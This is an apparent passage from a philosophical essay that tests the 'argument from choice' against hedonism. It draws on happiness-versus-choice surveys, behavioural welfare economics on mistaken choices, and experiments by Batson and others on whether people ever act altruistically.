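Slider answers are rough evidence. People may not know how they arrived at an answer that took them about 13 seconds, and careless responses would pull the averages towards the middle. But the answers changed sensibly with the question. When the economists asked about "the overall well-being of you and your family", respondents gave themselves and their families about equal weight (73 and 72 out of 100). When asked about "your overall personal well-being", they gave themselves 80 and their families 60.

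This affects how we should read the reversals. Suppose a father takes the $140,000 job to pay for his daughter's education. If he counts her happiness as part of his own, he may say that the job will make him happier, even though he expects to enjoy his own days less. The survey would then miss a sacrifice of his own pleasure. If he doesn't count her happiness, the survey would record the same choice as a reversal. But he made it for her sake, so it doesn't support premise 3, the claim that some of these choices are for the chooser's own sake.

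A similar problem arises when people think mostly about the present in predicting their happiness. They may seem to be giving up happiness when they are only postponing it. Nobody has asked people to explain their predictions about the two jobs in these terms, so we don't know how many reversals either problem explains.

### Satisfaction with life as a rival to pleasure

Consider a lawyer who leaves a prestigious firm to run a beach café. She enjoys nearly every day more than before, but when she thinks about her life as a whole, she is disappointed that she never became a judge. She has given up life satisfaction and gained pleasure, and a hedonist would say that she chose well. So a choice that lowers someone's life satisfaction is not in itself evidence against hedonism.

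Suppose instead she stays at the firm. She knows her life as a whole will be less pleasant, but she wants a life she can approve of. If she is right about the facts and is choosing for her own sake, her choice satisfies the first three premises of the argument from choice. A hedonist would have to reject premise 4, the claim that what she chose is good for her apart from any happiness it brings, or argue that her satisfaction is itself a pleasure.

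There is some evidence that people choose as she does. When Benjamin and colleagues predicted the medical students' rankings from happiness, life satisfaction and the ladder together, happiness during the residency added almost nothing to the prediction beyond the other two measures. This suggests that the students tended to prefer a satisfying programme to a pleasant one. The Happier Lives Institute notes that a high income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on momentary happiness, which could help explain why so many reversals favoured money.

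I'm not surprised, though, that the ladder agreed closely with the students' choices, because asking which programme would give you a life nearer to the best possible one is not very different from asking which programme you prefer. The students may also have overrated the programmes they had just ranked highest. Benjamin and colleagues think such effects inflate all the figures, and that comparing the questions is informative if the effects are about equally strong for each. But the effects might well be stronger for a question that asks for an overall verdict, as the ladder does.

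Some philosophers think wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, so your life goes well to the extent that you judge it to be going well. This view differs from hedonism because a person's judgement of their life can differ from how the life feels. Philosophers usually distinguish it from desire theories too, but the Happier Lives Institute suggests that life satisfaction might be an aggregate of people's desires about their lives as a whole. On that reading, the lawyer is satisfied to the extent that she gets what she wants from her life overall.

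The slider survey gives this reading some support. In preliminary results, respondents said their emotions had the most weight in their answers, but that comparing their lives with their goals had almost as much. People's answers therefore seem to reflect both how they feel and whether they are getting what they want.

The two theories also differ when someone is mistaken about their own life. A man who wants a faithful marriage above all, and wrongly believes he has one, may be thoroughly satisfied with his life. According to a desire theory, he is missing something that matters to his wellbeing. A life-satisfaction theorist must either say he is doing well or count only judgements based on accurate beliefs, which makes the view much more like a desire theory.

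Life-satisfaction theories have other problems. Michael Plant objects that if people can choose the standards for their own lives, someone with hair could make their life go perfectly by making having hair their only standard. The Happier Lives Institute calls this "automaximisation". Most of us can't change what we want so easily, but people do lower their expectations, and it isn't obvious that this alone makes their lives better. Another problem is that dogs presumably have no view of how their lives are going overall, yet we tend to think that a dog's life can go well or badly. Hedonists can easily explain this, because dogs can feel pleasure and pain.

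The argument from choice also applies to life-satisfaction theories. In the medical students' rankings, prestige had a weight of 2.5, but it had a weight of 0.7 in their predictions of life satisfaction and 0.9 on the ladder. Some students were apparently willing to accept a less satisfying life for prestige. If choices like these can refute hedonism, they can also refute life-satisfaction theories.

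## When is choosing less happiness a mistake?

An American visiting London looks left, sees an empty road, steps out and is hit by a taxi coming from the right. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use pedestrians like him as an example of people whose choices are a poor guide to their welfare. These pedestrians know that British traffic comes from the right, but they don't think of this as they step out.

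Premise 2 of the argument from choice is that some people who choose less happiness are not making a mistake. It would be false if everyone who chooses less happiness were like the pedestrian. His mistake is easy to spot because we know he wanted to reach the other side alive. We know much less about what the worker who takes the $140,000 job wanted, so it is harder to tell whether she made a mistake.

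### Two assumptions that settle the matter too early

Christopher Hsee, whose theory of lay rationalism treats reversals as errors, studied purchases such as sound systems. Suppose a shopper picks the more powerful of two systems while expecting to enjoy the other more. That looks like an error, because hardly anyone wants watts for their own sake. But we can call it an error only because we already know the shopper wanted the system for enjoyment. If we assume the same about a career, we are assuming that a career is good only for the happiness it brings, which is what hedonists need to show. If we count every choice of less happiness as an error, premise 2 is false by definition, and no choice could be evidence against hedonism.

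The opposite assumption, that people are always right when they choose deliberately, makes premise 2 true by definition. It is no more believable, because someone can study a fraudulent prospectus for a week and then deliberately invest their savings in it.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describes a similar circle in economics. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's "true preferences", then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. To escape both circles, we need a test of error that doesn't mention happiness or true preferences but still counts the pedestrian's choice as a mistake.

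### Choices that conflict

Bernheim and Rangel start by comparing a person's choices with each other. They describe a choice situation by the set of available options, X, and the circumstances of the choice, d, such as the time of day or the order of the options on a list. C(X, d) stands for the options that the person would be willing to choose in that situation. On their definition, x is unambiguously chosen over y if

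y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible situation (X, d) in which x and y are both available.

In other words, the person never chooses y when they could have x. Bernheim and Rangel then count x as better for that person.

Suppose a worker is choosing among three jobs. Job A pays $140,000 and leaves time for six hours of sleep. Job B pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half. Job C pays $80,000 and leaves time for six. When the advertisements begin with the salary, she takes A. When they begin with a typical day, she takes B. She never takes C if A or B is available. Bernheim and Rangel therefore count A and B as better for her than C, but neither as better than the other. They don't try to decide which advertisement brought out her real view.

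The rule also works for people whose choices are circular. Someone might choose apples over pears, pears over plums, and plums over apples. If they choose apples when all three are available, they don't always choose plums over apples, so the circle breaks. Every circle breaks this way, because the person has to choose something from the full set.

The rule doesn't depend on predicted happiness. If the worker takes job A however the advertisements describe it, A counts as better for her, even if she always expects to be less happy there. A hedonist has little reason to accept that, since Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice and don't claim that choices reveal anything deeper.

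For premise 2, the rule is more useful as a test of whether a choice is stable. Benjamin and colleagues' 2012 survey allows a rough test, because it asked some people for both a choice and a prediction of their happiness, and others for only one. Across 13 comparisons between these groups, the share favouring an option differed by a median of 5 percentage points for choices and 8 points for predictions. So choices seem to have been a little steadier than predictions.

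A stable pattern of choice can still be mistaken. A visitor who looks left at every kerb in London is wrong each time. Bernheim and Rangel therefore exclude situations where independent evidence shows that the person misperceived the options. Suppose someone chooses one option after hearing both described aloud, but the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the first choice. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in an excluded situation that conflicts with the person's choices elsewhere. The pedestrian made a mistake because he stepped out without attending to the traffic, and he waits when he does attend to it.

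### Misunderstanding the options

In Bernheim's later work, the central test of whether a choice is a mistake is whether the person misunderstood the options. In one example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, her favourite fruit. She prefers apples to pears, so she has chosen the wrong box, but she isn't mistaken about which fruit she likes. Bernheim calls her choice of box an indirect judgement, because the box is only a means to the fruit, and her ranking of the fruits a direct judgement. He argues that behavioural economics gives us reason to distrust some indirect judgements, but not direct ones. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an economist who disagrees with her simply has a different view of the good life.

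On this test, the worker makes a mistake if she would turn down the $140,000 job once she understood what it would bring. She might be wrong about the tax, or about how much her friends will admire her new title.

She might also be wrong about how much happiness she is giving up. Suppose she expects to lose half a point on a ten-point scale and thinks the money is worth it, but would actually lose two points. She is right that she will be less happy, so her case satisfies premise 1. Her bad forecast doesn't explain why her two answers differ, but if she wouldn't have accepted a two-point loss, it makes her choice a mistake by her own standards.

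A worker who understands both jobs and wants the more prestigious one isn't failing by her own standards, even if, as a hedonist might object, people can also be wrong about which ends are worth having. A hedonist who thinks prestige is worthless in itself should grant premise 2 in her case and reject premise 4, the claim that what she chose was good for her.

We rarely know what someone would choose if they understood everything, so economists look for circumstances that make misunderstanding likely. In 2008 John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian named five warning signs: the person chose passively, the choice was complex, they had little experience of it, someone was marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits fell at different times.

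The medical students who ranked hospital programmes chose actively and had plenty of advice. But they had never done a residency, the programmes had an interest in attracting them, and many of the benefits of a prestigious programme were years away. These signs are a reason to look more closely at a choice, but they can't show that it was wrong, since most people choose a career or a spouse with little experience of either.

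Choices that people repeat after living with the results are better evidence. If the worker does the tiring job for three years and then takes another one like it, she probably hasn't misjudged the hours. However, people make many important choices only once or twice, and three years in a job can change what someone wants as well as what she knows.

Sometimes a person's choices reveal an error. Bernheim cites a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin of someone who bets on repeated flips of a fair coin and believes that heads is "due" after a run of tails. Suppose that after four tails he would rather have $9 if the next flip is heads than $10 if it is tails. If he cares only about the money, he must think that heads is more likely, which is false. But the inference fails if he enjoys betting on a change of luck. Similarly, we could show that the worker's choice was a mistake if we knew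 that she cared only about being happy, but whether people care about anything else is part of what we are trying to find out.

### Weakness of will

People can understand their options perfectly and still fail by their own standards because their will is weak. Economists often model this by supposing that people count all future pleasure at a fraction, β, of its value, but count present pleasure in full. Suppose β is 0.7, and a student is choosing between a party on Friday worth 10 units of pleasure and a quiet night in that would make Saturday better by 12. On Monday both are in the future, so they count for 7 and 8.4, and she plans to stay in. On Friday night the party counts for the full 10 while the better Saturday still counts for 8.4, so she goes to the party.

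Economists usually side with the plan and treat the party as a lapse. But the model only describes what the student does, and Bernheim points out that it fits equally well with the view that people over-intellectualise when they plan and only appreciate what matters in the moment. Bernheim suggests that economists who always side with the planner may be successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. Bernheim makes an exception for addiction because neuroscience provides independent evidence of error. Repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards when the user encounters cues associated with the drug.

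To test for weakness of will, Benjamin and colleagues asked many of their respondents which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of all choices, this differed from the option they expected to choose. That is higher than the overall rate of reversals, so these cases could in principle include every reversal. But purpose, family happiness and status still helped to explain the Cornell students' choices when the economists left these cases out, and also when they replaced each student's expected choice with the one the student wanted to make.

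It isn't obvious that the second answer should overrule the first. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice about which choice to trust is just another choice made at a distance from the temptation, so it isn't an impartial way to decide between Monday's plan and Friday's party. People may also be describing an ideal. A driver who would see a truck hit a parked car and still go on to the concert may wish they were someone who would wait for the police, without thinking that waiting would be better for them.

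The direction of the reversals is a better clue. Weakness of will should lead people to choose pleasure now over happiness later. That could explain the students who would socialise despite expecting to be happier if they slept and did their schoolwork. It doesn't explain the more common reversals, in which students chose the practical career, the selective college or the tiring job. If those students were failing by their own standards, the cause was probably too much self-discipline.

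### Is there a true preference to find?

All these tests compare what someone chose with what they would have chosen without some error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always an answer to what the person would have chosen. They argue that economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and try to recover the agent's preferences by stripping the errors away. But someone might take cake when it is at the front of the canteen and fruit when the fruit is there, even though they know what both taste like and have made no reasoning error. Removing errors won't tell us which they really prefer, because there are none to remove.

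Bernheim shares the doubt. Someone may at once be pleased about work, worried about a relative and irritated by a mosquito bite. Bernheim thinks these feelings don't add up to an overall level of wellbeing until the person has to weigh them to make a choice or answer a question.

The Cornell survey contains some evidence for this. Aspects of life listed earlier had more weight in explaining choices, and happiness had less weight when it was one of 12 listed aspects than when it was asked about separately. So a question about which job to take may draw attention to the salary, and a question about happiness may draw attention to sleep. If reversals happen this way, neither answer is necessarily a mistake.

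Bernheim would still defer to the choice, because people who are choosing weigh everything up to get what is best for them, whereas people answering a question about happiness are only choosing words. Bernheim imagines a party guest who says that wine would make her happier but takes a soda because she has to drive home. She was using "happier" in a narrow sense, and her choice took more into account. A hedonist can reply that the question about happiness sometimes prompts more careful thought than the choice does, because it makes people imagine living with what they choose.

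Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative also has limitations. Rees-Jones (2024) writes in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that the behavioural approach has spread well beyond behavioural economists in some fields, but that critics often complain it has too many ad hoc theories and no unified framework.

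If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no fact about what the worker would choose without error. In that case, nobody can show that she chose correctly, as the argument from choice requires, or that she made a mistake, as the hedonist's reply requires.

### What the students said about their own reversals

After the scenarios, Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students whether any reversals they might have made were mistakes. Only 7% said yes, while 23% thought they would regret such a choice, so at least 70% neither admitted a mistake nor expected regret. The economists repeated their analysis after excluding various groups of students based on these answers, and the weights on purpose and the other aspects stayed much the same.

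We can't conclude that 7% of reversals were errors, because all the students answered the question, including any who had made no reversals. People also don't like to admit mistakes, and they can't report ones they haven't noticed. Before he saw the taxi, for example, the pedestrian would have said that he was crossing safely.

The figure for regret is also hard to interpret, because someone who takes a demanding job may expect to miss the easier one on bad days and still think she chose well.

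Other results from the survey make carelessness an unlikely explanation. Most students answered that they would "definitely" or "probably" choose an option, so few of the reversals can have come from people who had almost no preference. A one-standard-deviation increase in conscientiousness was associated with only a 2% lower likelihood of making a reversal.

### Do people know how they will feel?

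There is plenty of evidence that people are bad at predicting their feelings, so they might choose less happiness without realizing it. In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported that students in the Midwest and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. The students seem to have focused on the weather, which matters less in daily life than it seems to when someone asks about California.

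Most people expect to be extremely unhappy if they had a colostomy, an operation that leaves the patient with a bag to collect waste. Yet people who have had one report being about as happy as anyone else. The usual conclusion is that people underestimate how well they would adapt.

Bernheim disputes this because patients are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation. They may be less happy than their answers suggest, perhaps because they now use the middle of the scale for what has become normal to them, or because they are reluctant to admit sadness. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a seven-point scale, though low ratings were common for times in the past.

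The colostomy patients could also be as happy as they say and want their bodies restored for reasons other than happiness. They would then be giving up money, and whatever happiness it could buy, for something else. If so, what looks like a failure to predict feelings would be evidence for the argument from choice.

Psychologists also disagree about how to measure these errors. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that some apparent overestimates come from mismatched questions. People predict how they will feel about an exam grade, for example, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about other things. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who did much of the original research, replied that people also overestimate their reactions in studies without this problem.

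If Wilson and Gilbert are right that people usually expect events to affect them more than they do, the worker who expects to be less happy in the $140,000 job will probably lose less happiness than she thinks. She was willing to accept the larger loss, so learning the truth would give her no reason to change her mind. It might give her one only if she had underestimated the loss, as Bernheim says people may do with long commutes.

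Adler and colleagues tested whether better information changes people's choices. In their 2021 survey on health and happiness, respondents chose between a life of high wellbeing in poor physical health and one of low wellbeing in excellent health. Half of them, selected at random, first read a short text explaining that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt in time and live fulfilling lives. If people choose health only because they can't imagine being ill and happy, the text should have made them more willing to choose the life with high wellbeing. The table shows how many respondents chose that life.

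| How the survey described high wellbeing | UK, without text | UK, with text | US, without text | US, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feeling satisfied with life | 45.8% | 48.4% | 47.1% | 55.9% |
| doing worthwhile things | 44.5% | 47.9% | 48.3% | 52.8% |
| feeling happy | 57.3% | 58.7% | 56.6% | 61.7% |

The differences in the UK could easily be due to chance. The text had a clearer effect in the US, but about four in ten of those who read it still chose being healthy over feeling happy. Respondents' own health mattered much more than the text. After allowing for other differences, people in poor health were about 34 percentage points more likely than people in excellent health to choose the life with high wellbeing. The text raised the share choosing that life by only 2 points in the UK and 7 in the US.

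This is some evidence that most people who choose health aren't simply failing to foresee adaptation. But two paragraphs may not be enough to correct a mistaken picture of illness. People in poor health know what it is like, and they were the most willing to accept it in exchange for happiness, so healthy people may be more afraid of illness than they should be. Or both groups may just prefer what they are used to.

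The survey also told everyone that one of the lives was happy and would stay happy. Anyone who believed this did not need to predict how well they would adapt, so if they chose health, they must have done so for some other reason.

### How much can error explain?

We should expect more slips when students choose between interest and career than between an apple and an orange, because careers are harder to judge. But slips would go in both directions, and nearly all the Cornell students' reversals about careers favoured the practical option.

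An error can explain a pattern like that only if it pushes most people the same way. Giving too much weight to salaries, as Hsee's theory says people do, would have that effect, and it probably explains why some of the students chose the better-paid job. There would be more reason to think it explains the rest of those choices if students changed their minds after thinking harder about how each job would feel. The surveys didn't test this directly, but they did vary the order and spacing of the questions about choice and happiness. In every version, things other than happiness still helped to explain what the students chose.

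Some reversals don't resemble any of these errors. In a small pilot, Benjamin and colleagues asked students whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990, and in which case they would be happier. Most answered 1990 to both questions. Among those whose answers differed, most chose 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950. The results were similar when the economists asked about living in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained.

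The students may have had a rosy picture of the 1950s. If so, they mispredicted their happiness and weren't giving any up. But a student who understood both worlds and would still choose the freer one, even though she would be somewhat less happy in it, hasn't made a mistake by her own standards. A hedonist could more plausibly say that she was choosing for other women as well as for herself.

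## Do people ever give up happiness purely for someone else?

Suppose a father takes a $140,000 job to pay for his daughter's education, expecting to be less happy himself. A hedonist about wellbeing can say that this was good for her and bad for him. But that explanation only works if he really took the job for her sake. Psychological egoists deny that anyone ever does this, because they hold that people ultimately seek only their own benefit, whatever that consists in. In *Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist has to say that Pam ultimately wanted something for herself, whether or not she knew it.

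An ultimate desire is one that doesn't depend on another desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* contrasts this with an instrumental desire, such as wanting to go to Main Street because you want an espresso and believe the best espresso bar is there. Egoists can agree that the father wants his daughter to do well, but they think he wants it as a means to something else, such as feeling proud or avoiding guilt.

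Different kinds of egoism affect the argument from choice differently. One kind, psychological hedonism, holds that everyone always aims at the happiest life available to them. If that were true, nobody would knowingly choose a less happy life, so Premise 1 would be false and the argument would fail.

A broader egoism, on which people also want status or success for themselves, helps the argument. People could then knowingly give up happiness to get these things, but they would always do so for their own sake. Every sacrifice would therefore be self-regarding, and premise 3 claims only that some are. The hedonist about wellbeing could not explain any sacrifice as altruistic, even the father's, and so has a reason to hope that altruism is real.

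### "They did it because they wanted to"

Thomas Hobbes argued that people give only for their own benefit, because they choose to give, and whatever people choose to do, they do for some good to themselves. People still make this argument when they say that the father must have been pleasing himself, since he did what he wanted. But the fact that he acted on his own desire doesn't show that he wanted something for himself, since what he wanted was for his daughter to go to university.

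The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* that if we call every desire self-love because it belongs to the person who has it, then every action is self-love by definition. We would then need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates their own advantage from someone who ruins themselves to save a friend.

A better argument for egoism is that helping feels good, so people may help for that feeling. Butler replied that this pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. We enjoy eating food more than we would swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. Similarly, the father enjoys his daughter's graduation more than a stranger's only because he already cares how her life goes.

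This shows that pleasure in helping is no evidence of selfishness. It doesn't quite refute egoism, because the earlier desire might be instrumental. Someone could want food only because they expect it to relieve an unpleasant hunger. Similarly, the father might care about his daughter's prospects only because worrying about them makes him miserable. According to a story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Hobbes offered a similar explanation when asked why he had given alms to a beggar. He said it relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's.

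### What people do when they can walk away

The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for a way to tell whether people who help others, as Hobbes helped the beggar, ultimately want to benefit the other person or themselves. He distinguishes personal distress, such as feeling upset or alarmed, from empathic concern, such as feeling sympathetic and tender towards someone in need. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern produces a desire to help that person for their own sake.

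If Hobbes only wanted to relieve his own distress, he could have crossed the street to avoid the beggar. An altruist would not get what they wanted by crossing the street, because the beggar would still be hungry. So if people who feel empathy help only to make themselves feel better, we would expect them to help less when they can easily leave.

In 1981 Batson and colleagues tested this with 44 female psychology students. Each watched a recording of an actor, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. After two trials, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

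Half the students could leave if they refused, while the others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers gave them a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
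|---|---|---|
| Elaine is different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine is similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who felt little empathy helped only when refusing meant watching more shocks, as egoists would expect. Those who felt more empathy usually helped even when they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, so 18% is two people, but Batson's team found the same pattern when they varied empathy and ease of escape in other ways. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments that use this logic.

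In one experiment the pattern broke down. When the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even students who reported a lot of empathy tended to help only when it was hard to leave. This is compatible with altruism, because a real desire to help can be weaker than the desire to avoid pain. But it suggests that we shouldn't assume people would give up years of happiness for someone just because they would take a few mild shocks for a stranger. (The father presumably cares more about his daughter than the students did about Elaine.)

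Walking away may also fail to relieve distress. If your mother were in serious trouble and you left without helping her, you would probably go on thinking about her. An egoist can say that the students who felt empathy expected upsetting thoughts of Elaine to stay with them, and helped to avoid that. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds. People who felt more empathy were still more likely to help when they expected this to be fairly easy.

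### Guilt, reward and bad moods

Besides relief from distress, helpers might want to avoid being judged for refusing. In a 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. Some believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused, while others replied in a sealed envelope and believed that Janet would never learn anyone had asked them. Students told to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those told to read objectively, even when nobody would know if they refused.

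Even people who could refuse in secret might help to avoid feeling guilty. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, review experiments that gave people a good excuse for refusing, for example by telling them that most of those asked before them had said no. If empathy leads people to help to avoid guilt, a good excuse should make them less likely to help. The excuse made people who felt little empathy less likely to help, but those who felt more empathy still helped.

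Helpers might also want the satisfaction of having done a good deed. To test this, the researchers led people to expect that they could save another student from shocks, and then told some of them that the student would be spared anyway. Someone who wanted the satisfaction of rescuing the student should be disappointed. But people who felt empathy were about as pleased when the student escaped without their help as when they had helped.

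Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to cheer themselves up. People who felt empathy for Elaine were less willing to take her place if they had received unexpected praise or money before being asked, perhaps because they already felt better. In a second experiment, some people took a placebo that they believed would keep their mood from changing for a while. They also helped less, which makes sense if people help in order to improve their mood and this group thought helping couldn't improve theirs.

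Batson suspected that the praise and money had distracted people from Elaine. In 1989 Batson and colleagues told some people that they were about to watch a film that would lift their mood whether or not they helped. Among people who felt empathy, those who expected the film helped just as much as those who didn't. John Dovidio and colleagues found further evidence against Cialdini's theory in 1990, in a study where people could help a young woman with one of her two problems. People who felt empathy because of one problem were more likely to help with that problem, but no more likely to help with the other. If they had only wanted to cheer themselves up, they should have been more likely to help with either.

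Cialdini later proposed that people help those with whom they feel oneness. In 1997 he and his colleagues asked people to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best represented their relationship with someone in need, and to say how readily they would use the word "we" for the two of them. These answers predicted willingness to help, and adding empathy did not improve the prediction. If the helpers saw the other person as part of themselves, they may have been helping only themselves.

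Batson and colleagues replied that the studies had methodological problems, and they found a clear role for empathy in two experiments designed to avoid those problems. The idea that oneness makes helping selfish is also doubtful. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she and the woman of 70 are the same person. But people who choose overlapping circles don't necessarily believe that they are someone else. The father may say "we" about his family and count his daughter's happiness when he answers a survey about his own, but he knows that she will be the one at the lectures while he is at the office.

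Many of the older experiments were small, but William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) found strong support for the link between empathy and helping in a preregistered online study of 680 people. However, they doubt that telling people to imagine someone's feelings increases empathy much. Telling the comparison group to stay objective may instead reduce it.

That might help explain a less encouraging result from the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that, contrary to expectation, players did not give more after an exercise in taking the other's perspective. Another possible explanation is that empathy matters less when the other person doesn't obviously need the money.

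### Would evolution have made us care?

Egoists can respond to each experiment by suggesting something else that helpers might want for themselves. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson concluded in their 1998 book *Unto Others* that neither philosophical arguments nor the experiments had settled the question. Batson objected that the experiments had already ruled out the egoistic explanations Sober and Wilson offered. No experiment could exclude every possible selfish motive, but egoism becomes less believable if its defenders need a new one after each result.

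Sober and Wilson turned to evolution instead. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it reduces an organism's own fitness (roughly, the number of descendants it will have) and increases another's. A plant could be altruistic in this sense, so biological altruism doesn't show that anyone has altruistic desires. A mother who saves her child isn't usually a biological altruist, because her child's survival increases her own fitness. She may still want the child to be safe for the child's own sake.

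Sober and Wilson asked which of two kinds of parent natural selection would favour. The first cares only about pleasure and pain. When she believes her child is in danger, she feels distressed, and she helps because she thinks this will end her distress. The second also has an ultimate desire for her child to be safe. The first kind can fail in more ways, because she might not feel distressed enough or might find an easier way to feel better. If believing her child is in danger distresses her enough 95% of the time, and she then sees helping as the best remedy 95% of the time, she will help only about 90% of the time. The second kind has the same motive, plus one that doesn't depend on her distress.

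Sober and Wilson also argued that the second kind of parent would have been just as available to natural selection and would need little extra energy. They concluded that we probably have some altruistic desires, since parents who reliably look after their children leave more descendants.

Stephen Stich objects that this assumes too much about how the mind works. If parents had a built-in and almost unshakeable belief that neglecting their children would make them miserable, a purely selfish parent might care for them just as reliably. Armin Schulz defends a different evolutionary argument, that caring directly about others can be more efficient because people don't have to work out each time whether helping would benefit them.

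Even if this is right about parents, it doesn't explain why anyone would help Elaine. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson suggests that empathy for strangers is an extension of parental care, which in humans is flexible enough to include even pets. This is a plausible guess, but the evidence for altruism towards strangers comes mainly from the experiments.

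### Does the hedonist need altruism in particular?

In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Roedder raise several objections to Batson's methods and conclusions. In the encyclopedia entry, Stich, Doris and two other philosophers credit Batson with more progress in four decades than philosophers had made in two millennia, but they don't think he has shown that altruism exists.

One of their reasons is that many people believe in a God who knows what they do and punishes those who refuse to help. A sealed envelope wouldn't hide a refusal from such a God. If people also think that God is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone who arouses their empathy, the experiment with Janet can't distinguish altruism from fear of punishment. This explanation would be egoistic, and nobody seems to have tested it systematically.

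Their other reasons don't favour egoism. People might help because they have an ultimate desire to do what is fair or to follow a norm of their culture. They might also help out of habit, without any ultimate desire. The helper isn't an altruist in the philosophers' sense in any of these cases, because that requires an ultimate desire for someone else's wellbeing.

But these explanations help the hedonist about wellbeing as much as altruism would. Premise 3 requires people to choose for their own sake. If the father takes the job because he thinks parents have a duty to pay for their children's education, he isn't choosing for his own sake, even if he isn't motivated by tenderness. So the hedonist needs only the weaker claim that people sometimes act from motives that aren't self-interested. The experiments support this claim better than they support altruism, because some of the remaining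 explanations are neither egoistic nor altruistic.

It also doesn't matter much where these motives come from. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children as young as 18 months will stop playing to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even without any reward. Their parents may have rewarded them for helping before. But someone who learned to be kind because it brought praise can later want other people to do well for their own sake.

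### Giving that makes the giver happier

Butler thought that kindness was at least as good a route to happiness as ambition. A kind person who succeeds enjoys it as much as an ambitious person does, and one who fails still has the satisfaction of having tried to do good.

Some experimental evidence now supports part of this. In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either $5 or $20 in the morning and told them to spend it by the end of the day, either on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent the money on others were happier that evening, and the amount they had received made no clear difference. When the researchers described the experiment to other students, most expected people to be happier spending the money on themselves.

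Aknin, Dunn and colleagues repeated this kind of research in 2020 with many more people. Among 712 students, those who bought something for a stranger in need were happier afterwards than those who bought something for themselves. The effect was weaker when people only remembered past spending, with no reliable difference among 1,950 adults and a small one among 5,199 in a revised version of the study.

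So some apparent sacrifices may not reduce the giver's happiness. People who expect this aren't making a reversal. For example, most of the Denver patients who would wait for the police after seeing a truck hit a parked car expected to be happier if they waited. But someone who gives money away expecting to be less happy has still made a reversal, even if they cheer up afterwards. The hedonist can explain that choice only as one made for someone else, out of duty, or by mistake.

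These studies also involve small sums and measure happiness soon after people spend the money. The father is giving up an hour and a half of sleep every work night, perhaps for years, and we can't assume that his pride in his daughter will make up for it. Heathwood's student Korva, who gives up meat on principle and loses her health and some of her friends, is even less likely to end up happier.

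We can't tell which people are acting for others just from evidence that people can. Batson's experiment with the student who was spared the shocks suggests a way to find out. Suppose a grandparent offers to pay all the daughter's fees. If the father then takes the job with more sleep, he was probably giving up happiness for her. If he still wants the $140,000 job, and has nobody else to spend the money on, the hedonist will need to explain his choice by something other than concern for others.

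## Which of a person's aims count towards that person's own good?

Premise 3 of the argument from choice is that some people who choose less happiness do so for their own sake. To test it, we need a way to tell which of a person's aims are for their own sake. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job may want both to pay for a child's education and to impress their colleagues.

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, shows why this matters by challenging the view that what is best for someone is whatever they would most want if they had all the relevant information. In an example that Heathwood (2011) retells in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, a man wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college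 and lead happy lives.

The man obviously gave up his own good for theirs. But he knew what would happen and wanted it more than any alternative, so the theory implies that his death was the best outcome for him and that he sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to everyone who acts voluntarily and with full information, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible.

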